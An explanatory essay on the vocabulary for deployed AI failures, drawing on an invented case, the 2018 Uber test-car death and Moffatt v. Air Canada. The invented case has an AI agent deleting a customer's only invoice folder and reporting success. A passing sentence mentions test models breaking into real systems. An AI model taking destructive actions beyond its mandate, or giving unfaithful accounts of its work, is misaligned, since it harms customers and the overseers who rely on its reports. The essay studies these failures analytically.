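# Terms for the failures of deployed AI systems and their causes

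## What the basic terms mean and what each one claims

People describe the failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems in terms from several fields. Engineers speak of faults, malfunctions and hazards, lawyers of liability, AI safety researchers of misalignment and loss of control, and journalists of rogue agents. Two observers often use different words for the same event and so disagree, sometimes without noticing, about what caused it or who should be held responsible. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of the field's terminology, argues that framings and definitions shape policy agendas and can determine how well a law works. Courts in many jurisdictions also give legal terms their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts meant.

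Take an invented case. A company that stores files for other businesses runs an AI agent, a system that takes actions through tools such as a command line or company accounts. The agent has administrator rights over the company's servers. An employee tells it to fix an error: one server keeps running out of disk space. The agent finds a large folder named "old-exports", deletes it, confirms that the error has gone and reports success. The folder held a customer's only copies of its invoices. Five people might describe the morning like this:

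- The customer lost its files in an accident.
- The agent malfunctioned and deleted the customer's files.
- An employee misused the agent, and the customer lost its files.
- The agent went rogue and deleted the customer's files.
- The company lost control of its agent, which deleted the customer's files.

In all five descriptions, the files are gone. We can see how they differ by asking of each one what happened, what caused it, who or what intended it, and who is accountable for it.

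Calling the loss an "accident" means that nobody intended it, but leaves the cause open. Listeners often infer that nobody was careless either, which the speaker has not shown. "Malfunction" places the cause inside the agent and draws attention to the firm that built it, without identifying a defect. "Misuse" places the cause in the employee's conduct and usually implies blame, but leaves unclear whether the employee meant any harm and why the product permitted the deletion.

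"Rogue" implies that the agent has a will of its own. It doesn't explain what in the training, instructions or permissions produced the behaviour, and it omits the people who made those choices. Researchers use a less dramatic word, "misalignment", when a system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers or users did not want. "Loss of control" means that at some point people could no longer direct, limit or stop the system. That may be untrue here, because an employee watching the screen might have been able to cancel the deletion.

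### Fault, error and failure

The most exact vocabulary for causes comes from dependability engineering, which studies when people can justifiably trust a computer system's service. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) links three terms in a causal chain. A *failure* is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service, meaning service that carries out the system's function. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it and it produces an error. The error may then spread between components, and if it reaches the interface where users receive the service, the system fails. Many errors never reach that interface, for instance because the program overwrites the bad value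 before using it.

In the invented case, the failure is the disappearance of the invoices. The error is an entry in the agent's working record of the task that falsely marks the folder as unneeded. Several things could count as the fault. Somebody gave the folder a misleading name, an administrator granted deletion rights over everything, and the model's training left it too ready to guess a folder's purpose from its label. A second copy of the invoices would have been what Avizienis and colleagues call protective redundancy. The agent would have made the same error, but the customer would have kept its files.

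The word "adjudged" matters because a person has to pick the fault from among the candidates. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that the choice of a "root cause" is arbitrary, since an investigator could always add earlier events. Investigators stop where an event looks familiar, where they can correct something, where information runs out, or where the answer is politically acceptable. Her example is the friendly-fire shootdown of a US Army helicopter over Iraq in 1994. The official report listed the helicopter pilots' failure to change radio frequency in the no-fly zone. An independent account added that the US commander of the operation had exempted the helicopters from that rule, so the pilots were following orders.

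Whether a problem is labelled a "cause" can affect whether it gets fixed. After incidents with the Airbus A300, a bulletin proposed a change to the aircraft's flight control computers. Leveson writes that the bulletin recommended the change instead of requiring it because nobody had labelled the computer problem a "cause" of the incidents. China Airlines put the work off, and in 1994 one of its A300s crashed at Nagoya, killing 264 people.

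The chain also runs across systems, since one system's failure is another's fault. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies this to agents built on large language models (LLMs) that call tools on separate servers. When a server returns an error message or a result in the wrong format, it has failed, and that failure is an external fault for the agent. If the storage server had sent the agent an outdated list of folders in use, an engineer could correctly say that the server failed, and that the agent encountered a fault and then failed its customer. Shah et al. (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, found signs of this spread in agent software. About 42 per cent of the failures that surfaced as unhandled exceptions (a program halting on a condition it has no code for) were traced to poor error management across earlier steps, so where a failure appears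 is weak evidence of where it began.

Whether the agent in the invented case failed depends on the standard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates reliability (the agent completes its task) from safety (it does so within policy, or stops safely) and integrity (whatever the task had to leave intact is still intact). The agent did well on reliability, because the disk error went away, but it failed on integrity. The paper classifies a badly formed command that the agent notices and repairs as an error rather than a failure. An unauthorised disclosure of data is a safety failure, however good the final answer is.

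*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses these words in a different order. It follows another standard vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error comes first, as a wrong state or a human mistake, and a fault is its manifestation in the software. Anyone comparing two incident reports has to check which scheme each one uses.

"Fault" does not mean blame in either scheme, though Avizienis and colleagues do sort human-made faults by the person's state of mind. Malicious faults come from someone who wants to cause harm. They divide the others into mistakes, which people make without realising it, and bad decisions, which people make deliberately, often to save money or make a system easier to use. The administrator's sweeping grant of rights would be a bad decision, and people often recognise such a decision as a fault only after the failure.

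### Hazard, near miss, incident and accident

Safety engineers start from the loss and work backwards. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, whether of life, property or the purpose of a mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident if conditions outside the system are bad enough. The file company therefore had a hazard as soon as it let an agent delete files that had no other copy, weeks or months before any deletion. If the employee had cancelled the command in time, the event would have been a near miss, which is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

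The most widely shared definitions for AI come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard, a category that includes near misses, is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Since financial harm to an organisation counts as harm to property, the lost invoices would count as an incident once they cost the customer money. Laws on incident reporting define incidents differently. Calling something an "incident" claims only that an AI system had a part in some harm, whether or not the system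 malfunctioned or anyone intended the harm.

"Accident" is much less settled. Leveson uses it to mean an unplanned and unacceptable loss. *UMich Aero Lecture*, a set of slides on the same approach, includes intentional losses, so security breaches count as accidents. In ordinary speech an accident is harm that nobody intended, which rules out a burglary. Avizienis and colleagues use the term more narrowly still. They object to calling every mistake by a well-meaning person an accident, because some very harmful mistakes come from people who lack the competence for the job they have taken on. They add that it may take a board of inquiry or a court to tell an accidental fault from an incompetent one, so on their view nobody can properly call the deletion an accident on the first morning.

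### Why "malfunction" fits learned systems badly

A system malfunctions when it departs from its design or specification, so the term applies only where one exists. Leveson argues more generally that there can be no failure where nobody has stated or assumed any requirements, because any behaviour is then acceptable. She gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes worked as designed, so they did not fail, even though they could not prevent the collision.

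Programmers write down which folders a conventional file-cleaning tool may remove. A language model gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data, and nobody writes out what it should do with each folder. An investigator may therefore find no rule that the agent broke when it deleted "old-exports".

Avizienis and colleagues defined failure by what a system is for, not by its written specification, so a service can comply with its specification and still fail. The event then reveals a fault in the specification, perhaps only through its consequences, so they grant that failures can be "subjective and disputable". "Failure" therefore still applies to the agent, though this depends on a judgement about what the company wanted from it. "Malfunction" is harder to justify. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which applies Leveson's methods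 to AI, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) observe that an AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create hazards. They treat any departure from a system's safety limits as a loss of control, which would include the deletion of the folder. The deletion would not meet the definition they cite from the International AI Safety Report, under which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

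Car makers had the same problem and wrote a standard for it. An older series, ISO 26262, deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards from vehicles without such faults. It names two sources. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap in what the designers asked for, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit of technical capability, such as the range of a sensor. Either can stay harmless until a *triggering condition* brings it out. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard, although nothing in the car has broken. ISO singles out machine learning as a technology to which these causes apply. When its committee adapted the older definition of "hazard", it replaced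 the word "malfunctioning" with "hazardous".

The standard covers only road vehicles, but its distinction also applies to the agent's deletion. The delete command worked. Nobody had specified that deletions need approval, which is an insufficiency of specification, and the model could not reliably tell a discarded export from a customer's only copy, which is a performance insufficiency. The triggering condition was that a customer's files were in a folder with a disposable-sounding name. ISO concedes that a bad specification could be read as a fault, and keeps the two apart because an engineer repairs a fault but has to rethink an insufficient design.

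In ISO's usage, "misuse" means use in a way that the manufacturer did not intend, excluding use intended to cause harm. A driver who falls asleep while supervising an automated motorway assistant misuses the system in this sense, often because they trust it too much. An employee who leaves an agent to work unwatched, against the supplier's instructions, would be a similar case. In discussions of AI, "misuse" is usually a much more serious accusation, that a person used a system for a harmful or forbidden purpose.

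### Who must answer

Most AI systems involve at least three parties. The *developer* builds the model, the *deployer* puts it into service, and the *user* gives it instructions. In the invented case, these are an AI company, the file-storage company and its employee, and the customer who lost the invoices is none of the three.

Calling a party "responsible" can mean three things. *Causal responsibility* means having helped bring the outcome about. All three parties have some, because the folder would still exist if any one of the model, the permissions or the instruction had been absent. *Blame* means deserving reproach. *Liability* means being legally required to pay. *What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility for safety-critical AI, notes that a party can be liable without fault, whereas blame is typically appropriate only for someone at fault ("fault" here in its everyday sense).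 The storage company might owe its customer compensation under their contract even if everyone involved had acted sensibly. The employee, who typed the instruction, might deserve no reproach. The same study warns against leaving the nearest human operator to carry the whole burden after an accident, and recommends setting out the roles and potential liability of everyone with safety-related tasks earlier in a system's life.

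Holding the operator responsible works well enough for simple tools. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that people ordinarily do this for cars and guns, but that an autonomous system may have no operator. The paper suggests legal personhood for some agents as a practical remedy. The problem it describes is a *responsibility gap*, which *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) explains as a condition in which the usual criteria for responsibility, such as knowledge, control and causal connection, no longer hold. In the file company, these criteria were split among three parties. The administrator controlled the permissions, the employee gave the order, and only the customer knew what the folder contained. That is a reason to doubt any account that blames a single culprit or concludes that nobody is answerable.

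### What "deployed" means

Avizienis and colleagues divide a system's life into two phases, development and use. Development runs from the first concept to the decision that the system has passed its acceptance tests and is ready to serve users. Use begins when the system enters service, so a deployed AI system is one in the use phase. The phases can overlap, because the same scheme counts every modification of a system in service as development, and AI companies keep changing their models after release.

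A model under test is not deployed, but in 2026 models that companies were still testing reached real systems whose owners had no part in the tests. Perset and Aranda's definition of an incident covers the development of AI as well as its use, and they note that harm can occur before a system is broadly deployed. Avizienis and colleagues define an "attack" as an external fault with a malicious objective, so whether the word fits a model that breaks in during a test depends on what, if anything, the model was trying to do. That is hard to determine from the server's side, where the break-in looks the same as a criminal's.

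The table sets out what a speaker implies by choosing each of the main terms. "Open" means that the term alone gives no answer.

| Term | What happened? | What caused it? | Who or what intended it? | Who must answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The system did not do what it was for | Open | Open | Open |
| Malfunction | The system departed from its design or specification | A defect in the system | Usually nobody | Suggests the developer |
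| Insufficient design | The system worked as designed and created a hazard | A gap in the specification or a limit of capability | Nobody | Suggests the developer or deployer |
| Hazard | Harm could plausibly follow | Open | Open | Open |
| Near miss | Harm could have followed and did not | Open | Open | Open |
| Incident | An AI system had a part in harm | Open | Open | Open |
| Accident | Harm occurred | Open | Nobody | Open, though often heard as "nobody" |
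| Misuse | A person used the system for a harmful or forbidden purpose | That person's conduct | That person intended the use, perhaps not the harm | Suggests the user |
| Rogue agent | An agent acted outside its instructions or limits | The agent itself | The agent | Unclear; people drop out of view |
| Misalignment | The system pursued aims, or acted in ways, that people did not want | Suggests training or instructions | Open | Suggests the developer |
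| Loss of control | People could no longer direct, limit or stop the system | Open | Open | Suggests whoever had the task of control |

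## The 2018 Uber test-car death: what "accident" covers

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody meant her to die, so in ordinary speech her death was an accident. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The board issued it as a "Highway Accident Report". Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, agreed with the findings but added a statement that the crash "was not an accident", because accidents are unforeseeable and this crash was predictable and avoidable.

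### What the car, the operator and the company did

Uber had fitted a production Volvo with its own driving system, which steered, accelerated and braked along mapped routes. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact and about 350 feet away. Full braking from that speed would have stopped the car in 2.1 seconds. The system tracked her until the collision but never identified her as a pedestrian.

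| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | What it expected her to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stay still |
| 4.2 to 3.9 | Vehicle | Stay still, then move along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stay still, then move along the next lane |
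| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stay still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Move into the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it kept treating Herzberg as something new that was standing still. Its designers had also not planned for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew people did this. It trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators they often encountered them.

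The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but delayed braking for one second. Uber called this delay "action suppression". It applied whenever avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), or a very abrupt change in deceleration. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real, or the operator time to take over, but the system didn't signal to the operator that it was delaying. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. Vasquez therefore heard the alert only 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

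Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because false alarms might cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off, because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brake module could not rank competing commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, assuming ideal sensors. In the simulations, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

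Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so "malfunction" fits this crash poorly. In the terms of ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, the lack of a provision for jaywalkers was an "insufficiency of specification", and the unstable classification was a "performance insufficiency".

Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. But her lawyers said in court that she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone, and that the television programme was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of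 an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash.

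The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people who supervise a machine that seldom fails stop watching it closely. The problem gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable. The agency concluded that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

### What the word leaves out

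The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed three contributing factors at Uber, which it attributed to a poor safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against their complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Arizona did not require companies to submit an application if they tested with an operator on board.

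The agency's rules forbid it to assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages, although "probable cause" and "contributing factor" sound like a ranking of blame. Leveson's objection to root causes also applies to this ranking, since an investigator could have stopped tracing causes at a different point. By a simple count, seven of the agency's nineteen findings criticise Uber's design or management and two concern Vasquez's inattention, but the agency named only her inattention as the probable cause.

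"Accident" correctly describes the death as unintended, but people had deliberately chosen most of the conditions that led to it. Vasquez chose to have a programme playing, if the agency is right about her phone. Uber chose to suppress hard braking, switch off Volvo's system and remove the second operator. These choices would count as bad decisions, not mistakes, in Avizienis and colleagues' scheme of faults. The main cause that nobody chose was the misclassification of Herzberg, and Uber expected errors of that general kind, which is why it had a person in the driver's seat. Uber had also already caught 18 operators using their phones, which a listener who takes "accident" to mean bad luck would not guess.

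Landsberg's alternative has a drawback too. If a foreseeable event cannot be an accident, then hardly any road death is one, since crashes happen regularly and, as he wrote himself, investigators know how to prevent them. Leveson defines an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss, which plainly includes Herzberg's death. Landsberg and Leveson could agree on every fact about the crash and still disagree about whether to call it an accident.

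### Accidents, misuse and structure

In AI research, "accident" has a technical meaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents as unintended harmful behaviour that may arise from the poor design of real-world AI systems. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse as a prevailing approach. It defines misuse as the unethical use of AI, most clearly when the use is malicious, such as faking a video for political disruption. It defines accidents as harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and gives as a typical example a self-driving car that crashes because it misunderstands its surroundings.

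They argued that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. Someone thinking about misuse looks for a malicious person to stop, and someone thinking about accidents looks for an engineer who should have been more careful. But some harms would be about as likely even if any one person had behaved differently. They illustrated this with a contested theory about the First World War. European railways ran on interlocking timetables, which forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On this theory, the railways worked as intended and nobody misused them, yet they helped turn a crisis into a general war.

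Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore proposed adding a *structural perspective*, which examines incentives and surroundings. It covers how AI changes the situations people act in. For example, if AI helped one state find another's hidden nuclear missiles, the second state might feel pressure to strike first, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. It also covers how competition or career pressure leads people to build and run AI systems less safely.

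The Tempe crash is their main example of that second kind. They wrote that commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigations showed that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

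This account appeared nine months before the NTSB's final report and needs two corrections. First, the car detected something 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber's software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before, when it could no longer prevent one within its braking limits. Volvo's system might have prevented it. The early commentators who blamed the car's perception were therefore partly right. Second, the agency gives technical reasons for the missing braking: false alarms, radar interference and conflicting commands. Those reasons don't rule out commercial pressure, since a test car that keeps braking unnecessarily also makes a poor impression, but the evidence for that motive comes from other sources.

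The agency's findings support a structural reading on other grounds. Uber went from two operators to one to run more cars, and neither Arizona nor the federal government required it to show that this was safe. The paper's test gives a mixed result. An attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg, so one person's behaviour mattered a great deal that night. It mattered less over a longer period, because Uber had replaced nine operators for using their phones without changing the job, and the next operator would have faced the same long stretches of watching a car that almost never needed help.

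### Krueger's objection and the replies

AI researcher David Krueger went further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), asking people to stop using the division without caveats. He was writing about existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He expects any such disaster to come from reckless or negligent deployment, as companies race each other and persuade themselves that cutting corners is acceptable. He argued that calling this an accident makes a painfully obvious risk sound unpredictable and absolves the people who took it, while calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted the result. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he wrote, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

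Some replies discussed what "accident" means. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, pointed out that people often get blamed for accidents. A driver who shuts his eyes on a dare and crashes into a shop has done so accidentally, but nobody excuses him. The US government set up a commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the commission's report assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that when a product is already in service, calling a failure an "accident" leads people to ask why the maker hadn't dealt with the problem, as with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It was "structural" that sounded like an excuse to him, because it implies that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still thought that "structural" often describes reality better.

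On the other side, Olivier Coutu reported that road safety specialists are giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody was to blame. Researchers have tested this effect in experiments on the wording of crash reports. Coutu also distinguished "an accident", which tends to reduce the blame, from "accidentally", which means only "not on purpose".

In other replies, Byrnes wanted a word to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that does so because they wanted it to. He found that newcomers tend to assume the second even after he has told them many times that he means the first. Evan Murphy suggested replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger answered that a researcher who hears about "recklessness risk" will notice that he doesn't feel reckless and conclude that the warning is for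 someone else. Bensinger also thought such terms direct attention to the developer's psychology and away from the AI's properties.

Krueger's claim about the connotation of "accident" holds for some listeners but not others. Landsberg hears the word as Krueger does, and Byrnes does not. This is a reason to use the word carefully, but it doesn't show that the word is wrong. Krueger's objection to the pair "accident" and "misuse" is stronger, and he later wrote that the pair was his main target. Byrnes accepted this objection and gave his own example, in which two countries at war each use AI to win and the fighting between the systems kills everyone. The AI did what its makers asked, so this was not an accident in Byrnes's sense, and he would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse.

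Uber did not set out to hurt anyone in the Tempe crash, so its conduct falls under "accident", as does harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. Later taxonomies of AI incidents have many more categories, but a writer can separate these two cases simply by stating whether anyone intended the harm and whether anyone was careless. Criminal law already combines intent and carelessness in the offence of negligent homicide, with which prosecutors charged Vasquez. Krueger himself suggested "unintentional" as the better word in most cases.

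The Tempe crash gives less support to his point about competition. The agency's report shows that Uber accepted more risk to test faster, but it does not establish that pressure from rivals was the reason.

### The moral crumple zone

The Maricopa County prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Yavapai County, according to a letter from Yavapai's county attorney, Polk (2019). In March 2019, eight months before the final safety report, her office decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* quotes the letter's finding of "no basis for criminal liability". Fortune (2019) reported that Polk also asked the police to investigate Vasquez further, and that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

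Vasquez pleaded guilty in July 2023 to a lesser charge, endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR, the prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash was bound to happen eventually because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. Landsberg had used nearly the same reasoning to explain why the event was not an accident.

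Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) had by then named the pattern that the defence was describing. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation. Newspapers blamed Three Mile Island on "human error" by operators whose instruments had given them wrong information about the cooling water. When an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, many reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and gave less space to the iced-up speed sensors that had disconnected the autopilot, a problem that Airbus already knew about.

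Elish does not claim that this happens every time. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and its manufacturer was blamed. Months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software before the story became public. She expects crumple zones to form mainly in the first days after a well-publicised accident. Soon after the Tempe crash, the police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that the backup driver could face charges. Elish used the crash as an example before any charge or final report existed, so the later charge and report can be used to test her idea.

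The criminal case matches it closely. Prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber, although the company had designed her job and decided when the car would brake. The match is weaker outside the criminal courts. The NTSB's safety report criticised Uber at length and showed that the technology had faults, Arizona's governor stopped the company's tests in the state, and Uber paid a settlement.

Limited control is the harder condition to meet. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their job with bad information, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the road and could take over at once by touching the brake or the wheel. By the agency's account, she was looking at her phone against company rules. She deserved some of the blame, so her conviction is not a simple case of blaming the wrong person. The case still fits Elish's description because so little of the criminal blame went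 to anyone else. Vasquez could control the car from second to second, but she had no say in the braking rules, the number of people on board or the checks on operators. Uber had changed all three by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. The car braked in emergencies even if it could only soften the impact, a second person sat in the front, and a camera system alerted both the operator and a supervisor whenever the operator looked away from the road for several seconds.

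## False chatbot answers: "hallucination" and the words proposed instead

People usually call a plausible but false answer from a chatbot a "hallucination". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer complained about wrong information from the airline's website chatbot, and Air Canada denied that it was liable for the chatbot's answers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small claims in British Columbia, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and never used the word "hallucination".

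### What the tribunal decided

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied in time, but did not get the refund. An Air Canada employee admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

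Negligent misrepresentation is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim money. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found for Moffatt on every point. The duty arose because Air Canada was selling a service to a consumer. Rivers saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages.

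Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Taken literally, this would have excused the company from liability for its human employees' mistakes too. Rivers paraphrased the argument as suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was "responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". He replied that the chatbot was just a part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all of the site.

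Saying that "the chatbot hallucinated a refund policy" leaves out Air Canada, whereas an allegation of negligent misrepresentation must name a party that owed the listener some care and failed to take it. The legal term also applies whatever the software was. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it used, which may have been a language model or an older program that returned sentences typed in by an employee. If an employee had typed in the wrong rule, "hallucination" would be a false description. *AI Gone Wild*, a note on the case by the law firm Manatt, describes the chatbot as "fabricating" the policy, which the evidence does not establish either.

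The case offers limited guidance for future ones. Business Law Today notes that the ruling did not come from a court, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, treats it as a small step beyond older law on pre-programmed tools. Rivers didn't set out what reasonable care would involve, so a company that tests its chatbot thoroughly and still misleads a customer cannot tell from this ruling whether it would have to pay.

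### How "hallucination" entered language research

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception with no external stimulus, such as a voice when nobody is speaking. Computer vision researchers borrowed the word without meaning anything bad by it. In *Hallucinating Faces* (2000), Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade described software designed to add plausible detail to blurred pictures of faces.

The word took on a negative sense when language researchers adopted it. Katherine Lee and colleagues, in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), applied it to translations completely unrelated to the original text. Joshua Maynez and colleagues (2020) then studied automatic summaries of news articles and distinguished *intrinsic* hallucinations, which misrepresent something in the article, from *extrinsic* ones, which add something the article does not support. They found at least one of the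 two types in more than 70 per cent of the single-sentence summaries they examined.

An extrinsic hallucination in this sense can be true. If an article mentions "the mayor of London" and the summary correctly supplies the mayor's name, the name still counts as one because it isn't in the article. Maynez and colleagues were measuring faithfulness to a source, though they found that most such additions were wrong.

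People often ask chatbots questions without supplying a source, so researchers began to compare the answers with the world instead. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". It accompanies a paper of the same name by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), which keeps the two older types but redefines them. Intrinsic hallucinations now contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones contradict the training data or external reality, so the mayor's name would no longer count as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also mention a common rival definition, under which a hallucination is any output without a basis in the training data or the prompt.

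Critics object to the word "hallucination" on two grounds. It implies that the system has misperceived something, although a language model answering a typed question has no senses. It is also the name of a symptom of serious mental illness, and Søren Dinesen Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo argued in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* (2023) that applying it to AI was inaccurate and stigmatising to patients.

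The usual defence of "hallucination" is that the word is established and that researchers define it when they use it. Kalai and colleagues, for example, state that the phenomenon "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience", then use the term throughout. Specialists can easily separate the technical meaning from the ordinary one, as they do with a computer's "memory" or a "virus". The defence is weaker for readers who never see the definition, and it does not address concerns about stigma. The technical definitions also disagree with one another.

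### Confabulation, bullshit and plainer words

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose "confabulation" in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a guide to managing the risks of systems that produce text and images. NIST uses the term for false content that a system presents confidently. The term also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier statements. NIST noted commenters' concern that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines.

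Neurologists use "confabulation" for patients with damaged memories who fill the gaps with events that never happened and believe what they are saying. The word fits chatbots' false answers more closely than "hallucination" does, because the patient produces a false account instead of perceiving something false, and does not mean to deceive anyone. But like "hallucination," it is a clinical term for a human condition, and it suggests a sincere speaker with a faulty memory.

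In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater rejected both terms. They used "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech by someone who does not care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who cares what the truth is and tries to hide it. They distinguished *hard* bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from *soft* bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They argued that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit. Illinois Tech's library guide for students, *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, repeats their central claim that language models "are not designed to represent the world at all".

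Hicks and colleagues object to "hallucination" and "confabulation" mainly because both words suggest that something unusual happens when a model gets a fact wrong. They point out that the same process of predicting likely text produces both right and wrong answers, so the model is not in a more truthful mode when it answers correctly. This point holds even for readers who dislike the replacement term. The problem with that term is that it describes a program as indifferent to the truth. Indifference is an attitude, so the term invites readers to treat the program as something that could care about the truth.

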